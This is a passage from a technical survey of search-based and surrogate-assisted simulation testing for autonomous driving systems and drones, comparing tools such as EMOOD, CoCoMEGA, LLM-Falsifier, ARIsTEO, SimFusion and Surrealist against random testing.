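A car that crashes while speeding may have a different fault from one that crashes at a legal speed. In *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore search for combinations of violations. They tested a prototype path planner that Mazda had supplied for trying out testing methods. The planner has seven requirements, covering steering, safe distance, the speed limit, red lights, lane-keeping and two kinds of smoothness. Each is either met or broken, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns.

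Their tool, EMOOD, aims at one pattern per round. A genetic algorithm for many objectives, NSGA-III, worsens the scores of the requirements that the pattern breaks and improves the others. The round ends when the search finds the pattern or has used up its share of generations. EMOOD then picks the next target by combining two rankings:

- Severity puts patterns with more important violations first, and then those with more of them.
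- Likelihood uses the results so far. A pattern gains points if the search has already found the same violations together with others, and loses points if it has tried such a larger combination and failed. The effect weakens with each extra violation.

If the car has crashed while speeding through a red light, "crashed while speeding" moves up the list. The deduction for failed attempts is harder to justify, because a car that never breaks two rules together may still break either one alone.

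Each method had 20,000 simulations per run, and Luo and colleagues repeated every run ten times.

| Method | Patterns found, overtaking | Patterns found, turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 11.8 | 21.2 |
| NSGA-III, always aiming to break all seven | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| New target each round, by severity alone | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| EMOOD | 30.7 | 28.8 |

In the right turn, a genetic algorithm with a fixed target barely improved on random testing, and most of EMOOD's gain over random testing came from changing the target. All ten random runs together found 27 patterns in 200,000 simulations, fewer than a single EMOOD run found on average.

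One of the new patterns had four violations. The car sped up to 16.82 metres per second, just over the limit of 16.67, to get through a junction, braked late for a crossing vehicle, turned too sharply and hit another vehicle. When Luo and colleagues made the planner penalise speeding more heavily, the car got through the same scenario without breaking any rule. This is useful for diagnosis, but rerunning one scenario can't show that the change helps in others. A new pattern also isn't necessarily a new fault, because one bad decision can break different combinations of rules.

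### Searching for variety

Any search that keeps improving its scores tends to find many versions of the same failure. Sorokin and colleagues argue that this problem is inherent in Pareto search. With two scores, the failures usually fill an area, such as the region where both scores are below zero. The Pareto front is only a curve, so a search that converges on it leaves most of that area unexplored.

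They checked this on an automated parking system from Bosch, with a pedestrian crossing the car's path. The search could vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the pedestrian's starting time. They first ran a regular grid of scenarios to map the failures, then measured the average distance from each failure on the grid to the nearest one a search had found. Random testing covered the largest of three failure regions better than NSGA-II and did equally well on the two smaller ones. A particle swarm also did no better than random testing. Adding a reward for variety to NSGA-II roughly halved its disadvantage, on average over this system and a digit-recognition program. But a domain small enough to map with a grid is about the best case for random testing, because random points quickly fill a space with only three variables.

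Novelty search goes further and drops the safety score. It keeps an archive of earlier scenarios and prefers a new one that is far from them, typically measured as the average distance to the k nearest:

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

The distance between two scenarios may depend on their parameters or on what the car did in them. If it depends on road shape, for example, a gentle bend unlike any earlier road scores well even if the car handles it perfectly.

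A map of elites combines variety with a safety score. The program divides a few features into intervals, which gives a grid of cells, and keeps the lowest-scoring scenario in each cell. It compares a new scenario only with the one in the same cell, so a gently curving road with a score of 0.4 can stay in the map and be used to produce new roads, even if dozens of sharper roads in another cell score below zero. DeepHyperion applies this method to systems based on neural networks. BehAVExplor looks for variety in the driving system's behaviour. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that a later tool, DoFuzz, found more distinct failures than BehAVExplor on driving tasks in CARLA, and found them sooner.

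Simulations used to fill empty cells can't also be used to make a known failure worse, so more variety means less severe failures. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured both variety and severity in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*. Each of their tests runs a scenario twice, once as it is and once with a change that should make the car at least 20 percent slower, such as an added pedestrian at the roadside. The score measures how badly the car breaks that expectation, so here a higher score is worse. Their tool, CoCoMEGA, keeps one population of scenarios and another of changes, and judges each member by how well it works with selected members of the other population.

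The evaluation of CoCoMEGA used Interfuser, a driving system that was then among the best on CARLA's public ranking, with 200 simulations per run and ten repeats. With middling thresholds for how severe failures had to be and how much they had to differ from one another, CoCoMEGA found 3.8 distinct failures per run, compared with 2.1 for random testing and 1.8 for a plain genetic algorithm. But the failures from random testing were always the most spread out. When mild failures counted and had to be very different from one another, random testing and the plain algorithm both found more than CoCoMEGA. Random testing is therefore a reasonable choice for a first survey of odd behaviour, though an engineer looking for the worst behaviour would choose CoCoMEGA.

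### Steering the traffic during the run

The searches described so far fix the whole scenario before the simulator starts. If the car brakes earlier than expected, the pedestrian still steps out at the planned time and the test is wasted. With reinforcement learning, a program can control the other road users during the run, responding to what the car does.

In its simplest form, Q-learning, the program stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each action, it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′ and updates the value:

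Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The reward rises as the danger grows.

Suppose the car is 20 metres away and not braking, and the action "pedestrian steps out" has a value of 0.2. The program tries it and gets a reward of 0.5 because the time to collision drops. The best action in the new situation has a value of 0.8. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the value of "pedestrian steps out" rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.302. Over many runs, an action's value comes to reflect the rewards that follow later as well as its immediate reward. DeepQTest, whose three rewards Lu and colleagues compared, uses a neural network instead of a table of values.

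A genetic algorithm gets one set of scores from a run, whereas a reinforcement learning program can learn from every action in it. But the program may need many training runs before it does anything useful, and an update to the driving software can make part of what it learned obsolete. Zhang and colleagues used a related method, Monte Carlo tree search, on pedal inputs. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that tree search and similar sampling methods rely on a simulator that takes little compute to run.

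Researchers have used both methods to find car collisions, and *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also lists GARL, a reinforcement-learning tester for drones that land on a marker. The evidence that learning helps is mixed. MORLOT, a well-known tester, lost its advantage over random testing in a replication.

### Letting a language model choose

A language model can start with knowledge that the other methods have to discover. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use one to search for runs with negative robustness. Their program, LLM-Falsifier, sends the model a prompt and gets back one list of input values. It simulates them, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. The full prompt contains:

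- the formula to break, and the names and ranges of the inputs
- the ten most recent attempts with their robustness
- the output signals of each attempt at a few points in time
- the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness, with the signals at that moment.

The critical time helps because robustness alone doesn't show when in the run the near miss occurred. For example, one requirement is that a car must not exceed 120 during its first 20 seconds. In one attempt, the car used full throttle only in the first part of the run and reached 119.6 at the 20-second mark, so robustness was about 0.4. The prompt includes that time and speed, which suggests keeping full throttle for longer. Full throttle throughout takes the car to 120.2, which violates the requirement.

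Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements from the 2025 edition of a yearly falsification contest, including ones for the automatic transmission, the line of five cars and the F-16. It ranked first or tied for first on 14, with at most 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the contest tools. On six requirements, it succeeded with its first simulation in all ten runs. Each cell below gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, where there were any, the mean number of simulations they took.

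| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | Best contest tool | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 s | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| If engine speed stays at or below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed at most 35 for 4 s | 10 (3.3) | 10 (7.4) | 10 (74.4) |
| A gear-change rule (AT51) | 0 | 10 (8.7) | 1 (923) |
| A neural-network controller (NN) | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| A steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

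They tested a smaller model with parts of the prompt removed to see where the advantage came from. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and robustness values, the model needed an average of 25.2 simulations to break the 120 limit and failed in one run of ten. When the prompt included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "brake", the model needed an average of 1.4 simulations and never failed. The formula and names gave the model knowledge that Formica and colleagues had written into a score by hand.

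Names can't explain all of these results, though. On another neural-network requirement, which uniform random sampling never broke, the bare prompt succeeded on the first simulation every time. The model had nothing to reason from, so it probably guessed round or extreme values that happened to work. On one requirement for the five cars, the bare prompt succeeded in all ten runs and the full prompt in seven.

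The comparison also counts only simulations, not the time the language model takes to respond. On the transmission, each step took 82 seconds with gpt-5-mini, the model in the table, but only 4.4 seconds with a fast open model, so the simulation took at most 4.4 seconds. For the requirement in the second row, LLM-Falsifier's 3.3 steps would therefore take about four and a half minutes, and 74 random simulations at most five and a half. Saving simulations would matter far more with a driving simulator that needs two minutes per run. But these benchmarks are small control models, and none contains a full driving system with cameras and traffic. Gpt-5-mini is also a small model from 2025. The larger models in the study generally did better, so a current large model would probably need fewer attempts where names help.

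### Does guided search beat random testing?

The 2023 contest between road generators gave every tool three hours. The tools tested BeamNG's built-in driver and DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images and drove at up to 25 km/h. DAVE-2 failed much less often than the built-in driver. CRAG found an average of 6.0 DAVE-2 failures per run, RIGAA 4.2, RoadSign 2.4, and the other three tools 1.4 or fewer each.

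The choice of generator clearly matters, but the contest doesn't show that guidance matters, because no random generator took part. As Biagiola and colleagues describe the tools, the winner, CRAG, builds roads from a combinatorial model of lengths and curvatures. RIGAA, in second place, combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search. But Spirale, which came last, is also search-based, and RoadSign, which came second to last, optimises several objectives.

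The ranking used a map whose cells group tests by four features: the directions the road covers, its sharpest curvature, the spread of the car's steering angles and the car's average position in the lane. In an average three-hour run, CRAG, the best tool, reached only about 11 percent of the cells in which any tool had found a failure.

Studies that include random testing have mixed results. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that a genetic algorithm caused twice as many collisions in Apollo as random testing on the same budget, and that the collisions were more varied. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), a search for new kinds of situation exposed an average of 5.05 of seven planted faults per map, and random testing exposed 4.50. The difference was not significant.

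| Test | Count | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMOOD, overtaking, 20,000 simulations | violation patterns | 30.7 | 11.8 |
| EMOOD, turning right, 20,000 simulations | violation patterns | 28.8 | 21.2 |
| CoCoMEGA, 200 simulations | distinct severe failures | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Plain genetic algorithm, 200 simulations | distinct severe failures | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Situation coverage | planted faults, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.50 |

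Besides the rarity of failures, guided search's advantage over random testing depends heavily on whether the comparison counts what the search was aiming for. EMOOD, for example, won by a wide margin on violation patterns, which it targets. Random testing does well when there are few variables or when the aim is to cover a whole failure region. A small budget also hurts guided search, since with a population of seven, 200 simulations allow fewer than 30 generations. The plain genetic algorithm's result shows that using the scores does not guarantee an advantage.

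In the falsification benchmarks, the value of guidance depends on how many simulations an engineer can run. With 1,500 available, uniform random sampling found violations of 12 of the 21 requirements in all ten runs, so guidance is unnecessary for those 12. If the engineer can run only ten, guidance makes a large difference. For one transmission requirement, random sampling needed 251 simulations on average to find a violation, while the best contest tool needed about six.

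Outside driving, *TESTNAV* (2026) compares ways to find combinations of disturbances that degrade a system's performance while changing its input only slightly. On a measure of how quickly each search found the best trade-offs, Pareto-guided search scored 0.704, greedy search 0.557 and random search 0.510. But the study's goal was to find these trade-offs, which suits Pareto search better than the goals of most safety testing do.

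"Random" also refers to different baselines in different studies. Yousefizadeh and colleagues use a random baseline that generates every test from scratch. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses one that picks scenarios from an existing collection and alters them at random, which may be easier or harder to beat depending on the collection. In nearly all these studies, the team that ran the comparison had also built and tuned the guided tool, so its lead is probably larger than another team would get.

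*Drivora* (2026) offers a shared infrastructure for search-based driving tests, which should make independent comparisons easier. Some companies would still find search hard to apply. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found AutoFuzz's evolutionary search promising, but many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives, which a search cannot freely change.

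## Predicting the score without a full simulation

One computer can run 720 two-minute tests a day, or 288 five-minute tests. A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 needs 1,000 tests to complete 20 generations. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023) report searches of about that size in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*. An emergency-brake test took 1.2 minutes on average, and each search ran for 24 hours. In a later study of automated parking, each test took only 19 seconds, but comparing two algorithms with ten repeats each still took 100 hours.

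Drone tests are slower, at around two minutes each (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2024, *AmbieGen at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition*). The competition allowed 200 simulations, enough for a first population of 50 and six more generations of 25.

Testers therefore look for a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts the score without running the full simulator.

### Learning the score from earlier runs

The most direct surrogate is a regression model. The tester runs some scenarios in full, records the parameters and score of each, and fits a function that predicts the score from the parameters. The function can then predict a new scenario's score almost immediately.

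The search can run entirely on these predictions, with full simulations only for the final tests. It can also use them to discard poor candidates and simulate the rest. Nejati and colleagues also describe a more cautious method in which several surrogates score each scenario and the full simulator runs only when their predictions differ widely.

A single surrogate can be used cautiously if its predictions have an error margin. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of this kind by Jodat and colleagues. Suppose the surrogate's average error on held-back runs is 0.5 metres. A predicted score of 0.9 then gives a range of 0.4 to 1.4, which is entirely above zero, so the program accepts the scenario as a pass. A prediction of 0.3 gives a range of −0.2 to 0.8, which includes zero, so the program runs the simulator. But the average error is a narrow margin. If the errors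 follow a bell curve, a prediction just outside the margin has the wrong sign about one time in five.

A learned model can also guide the search without predicting scores. In Nejati and colleagues' searches, the program fits a decision tree to the results so far, identifies the regions where failures are common, and searches inside them. This found considerably more distinct failures than plain NSGA-II on both the emergency brake and the parking system. However, two failures counted as distinct if they differed even slightly in a single input value. By the end of the parking runs, plain NSGA-II had also caught up on one standard measure of Pareto front quality.

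### A simpler simulator, or just a route

A surrogate can be a simplified simulator instead of a learned model. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) keeps the drone's real obstacle-avoidance planner and simplifies everything around it. The program takes the positions of two boxes, draws the depth image the drone's camera would capture, and passes it to the planner. It then moves the drone up to 30 centimetres towards the next point on the planned path, without modelling motors or flight control, and repeats. The output is an estimated flight path and its smallest distance to a box.

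The full simulator calls the planner every 100 milliseconds, while the simplified one calls it again as soon as the planner finishes, after about 8 milliseconds. This makes the simplified simulator roughly ten times faster. The full simulator then reruns the tests that look dangerous, which catches false alarms but not failures that the simplified simulator missed. Such misses are a real possibility because Shrinah and Eder based the drone's assumed speed and turning rate on rough comparisons of a few flights.

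AmbieGen leaves out the drone altogether. In Humeniuk and Khomh's contest version, a scene is a list of 25 numbers: the number of boxes, and six numbers for each of up to four boxes. A standard path planner called RRT* finds a route past the boxes, and the length of the route is the score. A higher score is worse for the drone here, since a long route means many detours. If the length reaches 30 units, the program runs the full simulation. If the drone then comes within 1.5 metres of a box, the scene gets a bonus of

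10 + 10/n,

where n is the number of boxes. A failure caused by one box earns 20 extra points, and a failure that took four boxes earns 12.5.

AmbieGen found failures in all six of the contest's case studies. But route length doesn't measure how close the drone comes to obstacles. Two walls with a 2-metre gap between them, directly ahead of the drone, hardly lengthen the route, so AmbieGen would probably never simulate them, even though a drone half a metre wide would pass within 0.75 metres of a wall.

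### Predictions that need a run first

Some predictors work from a recording of a run, so that run still has to be simulated. Their predictions can help the search choose what to run next.

SimADFuzz, the tool by Yang and colleagues that scores a whole sequence of events instead of its worst moment, is one of these. For every vehicle at every time step, it takes two numbers each for position, speed and acceleration, and one for heading. A Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, turns the sequence into a probability that the run contains a violation. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 short scenarios. The search uses this probability as one of four scores, alongside the minimum distance, the number of distinct violations, and a prediction based on the shape of the road.

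A wrong probability can lead the search to choose poor parents, but it can't create a false failure, because the simulator detects the violations itself. In three hours, the full tool found 24 distinct violations, compared with 14 for a version with random selection and random mutation. Some of that gain came from a mutation rule that replaces vehicles when they are stuck or driving away.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents Foresee, which looks for near misses in runs that passed. It uses recorded motion to find road users that came close to the car, then checks whether their paths crossed the car's. If they didn't, Foresee slightly changes the car's speed and turning rate and checks whether any of the resulting paths would have passed within 2 metres of the other road user. It outputs a ranked list of risky moments.

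Foresee then cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of these moments and runs it again with small changes, such as a different model of car. It reports only collisions that happen in the simulator, so a bad forecast wastes a short run but doesn't produce a false report. The table shows the average number of collisions for two driving systems, with 10-second clips and up to four risky moments per run.

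| How the program chose the moments | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.7 | 20.7 |
| SelfOracle, which looks for unusual camera images | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 |

For InterFuser, the study also tried a clip around almost every second of every run. That found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found 40 percent as many in 6.4 hours. The forecast is therefore useful when time is limited, but it misses most of the collisions that small changes can cause. Some of the changes are also not so small, such as giving the nearest vehicle a random steering angle up to full lock.

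### One drone surrogate for every mission

A learned surrogate needs training runs, and a drone's next mission may follow a different route. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) try to train the surrogate once and reuse it on other routes. Their idea is that a box 3 metres to the left of the flight path should present the same problem whether the drone is flying north or east.

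The surrogate predicts the minimum clearance for one reference mission, a straight flight through the middle of the area where boxes may stand. Each test has two boxes, each described by five numbers: width, height, two centre coordinates, and rotation. These ten numbers go into a small neural network with about 1,400 weights. One branch processes each box, and a final part combines the branches' outputs into a clearance in metres.

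Shrinah and colleagues ran 2,716 tests of the reference mission in the full simulator. At two minutes each, these would take nearly four days. They used 80 percent of the tests for training and the rest for validation. To cover many kinds of scene, their generator first picked categories, such as a low or high rotation and a narrow or wide passage, and then drew exact values within them.

For a new mission, the program looks at each straight segment of the route and finds the largest rectangle that is centred on the segment and fits inside the test area. It picks the segment with the largest rectangle. It then generates boxes in the reference frame, where the surrogate can score them, and moves the chosen ones onto the real route. If the segment starts at (a, b) and is turned by an angle θ from the reference path, a box at (x′, y′) moves to

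x = a + x′ cos θ − y′ sin θ

y = b + x′ sin θ + y′ cos θ,

and its rotation increases by θ. Suppose the reference path runs north from (0, 0) and the new segment runs east from the same point, so θ is −90 degrees. A box at (−3, 10) is 10 metres ahead of the drone and 3 metres to its left. It moves to (10, 3), which is still 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left.

The program chooses its tests in two stages, each with 100 rounds of new candidates. In the first, it keeps the tests with the lowest predicted clearances. In the second, it swaps in new tests that make the collection more varied, as long as their predicted clearance is at most 1.5 metres. The full simulator then runs every test that remains.

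Of these 900 full simulations, 375 (42 percent) were critical, meaning that the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box. Of the 2,716 training runs, 265 (about 10 percent) were critical. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the training runs used the reference mission and the 900 simulations used three contest missions. If the critical tests found during training are of no use for the new missions, the surrogate needs about 830 guided simulations to find as many critical tests as its own random generator would have found in the same total number of simulations, including training.

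The surrogate's predictions were much less accurate on the contest missions than on the validation tests. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes.

| Tests | Passes through the obstacle area | Prediction error | Critical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set, reference mission | 1 | 0.50 m | about 10% |
| Contest mission 4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| Contest mission 2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
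| Contest mission 5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

An error of 1.46 metres is nearly as large as the 1.5-metre threshold. Suppose the surrogate predicts a clearance of 1 metre and its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The true clearance would then be above 1.5 metres about 16 percent of the time if the errors are as large as in validation, and 37 percent of the time if they are as large as in mission 5.

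Shrinah and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the other parts of the route. The surrogate learned from runs in which the drone crosses the area once, but on missions 2 and 5 the drone comes back and may approach the same boxes from another direction. This fits the order of the errors in the table, but it can't be the whole explanation. An extra pass can only lower a run's minimum clearance, so by itself it would make tests more dangerous than predicted, yet more than half of the chosen tests were safer than predicted or ran out of time. The drone may also reach the chosen segment with a different speed or heading than in training, which could lead the planner to choose a different path around the boxes.

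### When the search finds the surrogate's mistakes

Another cause is the search itself, which picks the scenarios with the lowest predicted scores. A prediction can be low because the scenario is dangerous or because the surrogate has underestimated the score. The more candidates the search examines, the more of these underestimates it selects.

Suppose 10,000 scenarios all have a true clearance of 3 metres, and the surrogate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. About 13 of the scenarios will have a predicted clearance below 1.5 metres, and the lowest prediction will be around 1.1 metres. A search that keeps the ten lowest predictions will return ten apparent near misses, all false. The surrogate's average error doesn't reveal this problem because it measures the typical error, and the search selects scenarios with extreme errors.

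Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, use these false finds to improve the surrogate. Their tool, ARIsTEO, works in a loop:

1. It runs the full model once and fits a surrogate to the recording.
2. It searches the surrogate for a run that breaks the requirement.
3. It runs that test on the full model. If the test fails there too, the search is over.
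4. If the test passes, ARIsTEO adds the new recording to its training data, fits the surrogate again and goes back to step 2.

Each false alarm therefore gives the surrogate new data in the place where it was wrong. The surrogate predicts the whole recording instead of the score. In its simplest form, it calculates each output y from recent outputs and inputs u:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + b₁u(t−k) + b₂u(t−k−1) + …

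Fitting the surrogate means finding the values of a and b that best reproduce the recording. Here, k is the delay before an input takes effect. The tool then calculates robustness from the predicted outputs by the usual rules, so this step adds no error of its own.

Menghi and colleagues built ARIsTEO for slow models, such as a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of flight. A thousand such runs would take 58 days. ARIsTEO can build a first surrogate from one run because the run contains more than two million time steps. One requirement was that the satellite stay within 2 degrees of its target orientation, and two others were stricter. ARIsTEO found violations of all three, in about four hours each. S-TaLiRo, which searches the full model directly, found no violations of the two stricter requirements in the same time, though it had time for fewer than three simulations.

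Menghi and colleagues ran a more informative comparison on five small models. They gave each tool the number of rounds it could have completed in equal time on a slow model, and repeated every search 100 times. Averaged over the models and six budgets, ARIsTEO found a violation in 48 percent of searches and S-TaLiRo in 24 percent. Much of the gap comes from the automatic transmission model, where ARIsTEO found a violation in 85 to 100 percent of searches and S-TaLiRo in 4 to 13 percent. On two smart-home models, both tools nearly always failed, and ARIsTEO did no better than S-TaLiRo. Those models have more outputs and shorter recordings, which makes it harder to fit a good surrogate.

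The loop corrects only false alarms. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a scenario is safe, the loop never runs that scenario on the full model, so it never detects the mistake. To estimate how often this happens, a tester has to run a random sample of the rejected scenarios on the full model.

### Choosing between a cheap and a full simulator

Sorokin and colleagues include such a check in their evaluation of SimFusion, which uses two simulators in one search. The faster simulator uses a much simpler model of how the car moves and gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles, so the software doesn't have to detect them from laser scans. An emergency-brake test takes a little over half as long there as in the full simulator, and a motorway lane change takes a quarter as long.

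SimFusion predicts whether the two simulators would give the same verdict, rather than predicting the score itself. To train its classifier, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and labelled each one "agree" or "disagree". During the search, the classifier takes a scenario's parameters and returns the probability of agreement. If the probability is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simulator that needs less computation, and otherwise in the full one. The search uses the score from whichever simulator ran.

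The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and in 62.3 percent for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all of the matching results were passes. For Autoware Mini, the simpler simulator detected only 11 percent of the failures that occurred in the full one.

The table gives the average number of failures found per search over six searches, counting only those the full simulator confirmed. The regression column shows results for the method with the error margin.

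| Test | Time per search | Cheap only | Full only | Regression | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware, pedestrian crossing | 3 h | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Autoware, car cutting in | 2.5 h | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| FrenetiX, lane change | 6 h | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

SimFusion's failures were also more varied. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures from the pedestrian test into clusters. SimFusion's failures fell into 94 percent of the clusters, compared with 60 percent for the full simulator alone. The regression method found more than twice as many failures as the full simulator alone, but they fell into only 11 percent of the clusters.

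Sorokin and colleagues' own figures suggest that the classifier contributes only a small part of SimFusion's lead, although they credit the lead to it. The best classifiers had F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.86 for the two Autoware tests and 0.75 for FrenetiX. If those scores are for detecting agreement, a program that always answered "agree" would score about the same, 0.88 for Autoware and 0.77 for FrenetiX. They also tested a version that chose the simulator at random, and SimFusion's advantage over it was 17 percent for Autoware and 22 percent for FrenetiX. By that measure, the random version would find about 36 FrenetiX failures per search, more than twice as many as the full simulator alone.

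In the cutting-in test, SimFusion found 38 percent more failures than the search with only the full simulator, even though it ran slightly fewer tests, so saved time doesn't fully explain the improvement. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the two simulators' scores lead the search to different places, so a search that uses both may explore more widely.

The training runs for the pedestrian test took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, they raise the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, the time per failure would be about 150 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds with the full simulator alone. SimFusion is therefore worth setting up only for a test that engineers will search repeatedly.

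Sorokin and colleagues then took a sample of the tests that had passed in the simpler simulator and ran them in the full one. In the pedestrian test, 20 percent of the sample failed, and for FrenetiX, 16 percent failed. SimFusion had recorded all of these failures as passes.

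## Drone obstacle avoidance as a complete example

Most of the drone studies so far test PX4, an open-source autopilot that both researchers and drone makers use, together with PX4-Avoidance, a separate module that steers the drone around obstacles. Many groups test this pair in the Gazebo simulator against the same requirement, so one example can cover each step from the requirement to a reported failure.

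### The drone and its requirement

PX4 flies from waypoint to waypoint. At each time step, it calculates the next point to fly to, as three coordinates and a heading, without accounting for obstacles. PX4-Avoidance compares that point with what the camera shows and replaces it if it would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. The drone in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025), like many commercial drones, detects obstacles with a single forward-facing stereo camera, so it has to turn to see a wall beside it.

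*Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025) identifies the module's planning algorithm as 3DVFH\*. Algorithms in this family classify the directions around the drone as blocked or free, then look a few steps ahead along the free directions before choosing one.

The usual requirement is that the drone stay at least 1.5 metres from every obstacle, a distance that suits the size of this drone. To test it, an engineer writes a text file listing the drone's settings, the boxes in the simulated world, the mission and the number of repeats. A program called Aerialist reads the file, builds the world in Gazebo, starts the same PX4 software that a real drone would run, flies the mission and collects the log, which gives the drone's clearance from the obstacles. The same file can produce quite different flights, so repeats are necessary. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime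 Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes how Aerialist can also spread them over a computer cluster.

### Copying a real flight

Aerialist runs the tests, and a search tool called Surrealist generates them. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) presents Surrealist as a two-step method. It first copies a real flight into the simulator, then changes the copy until the drone gets into trouble. Staying close to a real flight is meant to make the test scenes more realistic than invented ones.

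In a test of the first step, a real drone flew across an otherwise empty car park with a cargo container about 12 metres long in its way. The flight log contains the drone's path but not the container. Surrealist therefore puts a 3-metre cube in the simulated car park and moves, turns and resizes it until the simulated drone follows the same path as the real one.

The score for this step is the dynamic time warping distance between the two paths. It pairs up their points in order, lets either path wait for the other, and adds up the distances between the pairs. For point i of one path and point j of the other, the running total is

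D(i, j) = d(sᵢ, tⱼ) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}.

The search reduced this distance from 383.5 to about 63 when the cube started on one side of the direct route, and from 116 to 59 when it started on the other. Repeats of one unchanged simulation differed by an average of 58.5, so the copies were about as close as the simulator allows. The largest gap between the matched paths was still a little over a metre.

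Ten searches produced ten somewhat different boxes, but they all sent the drone along nearly the same route. The differences between the boxes may start to matter if the next step moves something close to the box.

### Adding a second building

The experiment on the second step started from a separate simulated mission, not from the car park. The drone climbs to 10 metres, flies to a waypoint about 50 metres away and returns, with a 20-metre building on the direct route. So the experiment tests whether Surrealist can find failures, but not whether failures found near a real flight are more realistic.

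Surrealist adds a second building of the same size, 15 metres to the right of the first, where it has no effect on the flight. The search may then move it along two axes, one at a time, by adaptive greedy steps:

1. It tries the building 4 metres to either side of its current position and simulates both scenes.
2. It keeps the better scene if that improves on the best so far.
3. If neither is better, it halves the step.
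4. If it has moved the same way more than five times in a row, it doubles the step.

The search uses large steps to cover open ground quickly and small steps to refine a promising position. Khatiri and colleagues allowed 50 scenes per search and flew each scene ten times.

The score adds two distances:

f = S + 2m

m is the minimum clearance, and S is the smallest sum of distances to all obstacles at any one point of the flight. Lower values are worse for the drone. The 2023 paper's formula omits the minus sign that its maximising algorithm needs, but MazraehKhatiri's thesis adds it. As with other added scores, zero doesn't mark the failure threshold, so a separate check has to decide whether a flight failed.

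All ten searches found a scene in which the drone crashed, so the minimum clearance fell from 3.36 metres to 0. In repeated flights through the final scenes, the drone crashed in 25 percent of flights and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84 percent, crashes included. In the published example, the search had moved the second building almost 8 metres to the left and 1.1 metres along the other axis, which left a gap that the drone sometimes entered and sometimes avoided.

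The zero comes from the worst of ten flights, because Surrealist scores each scene by its worst run. The search was also not compared with random placement. It varied only two coordinates, so 50 random positions might have revealed the same gap.

MazraehKhatiri calls the result a latent bug in the navigation software, though the experiment does not trace it to any part of the code. There is still good reason to blame the software, because the drone had a safe route in the scenes where it crashed. Khatiri and colleagues say that when the two buildings stood closer together, the drone always flew safely around the left of the first one. The second building stands on the right, so moving it away cannot have blocked that route.

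### What the summed distance rewards

The same remark raises a problem for the score. Khatiri and colleagues include S because it favours obstacles that are close together, but the closest arrangements were safe.

The term helps in some cases but not in others. Suppose, for example, that the first box is 5 metres wide and the drone flies straight, either between the boxes or past the left side of the first.

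| Gap between boxes | Route | Clearance m | Sum S | Score S + 2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | through the gap | 3 m | 10 m | 16 |
| 5 m | through the gap | 0.5 m | 5 m | 6 |
| 2 m | around the left | 3 m | 13 m | 19 |
| 1 m | around the left | 3 m | 12 m | 18 |

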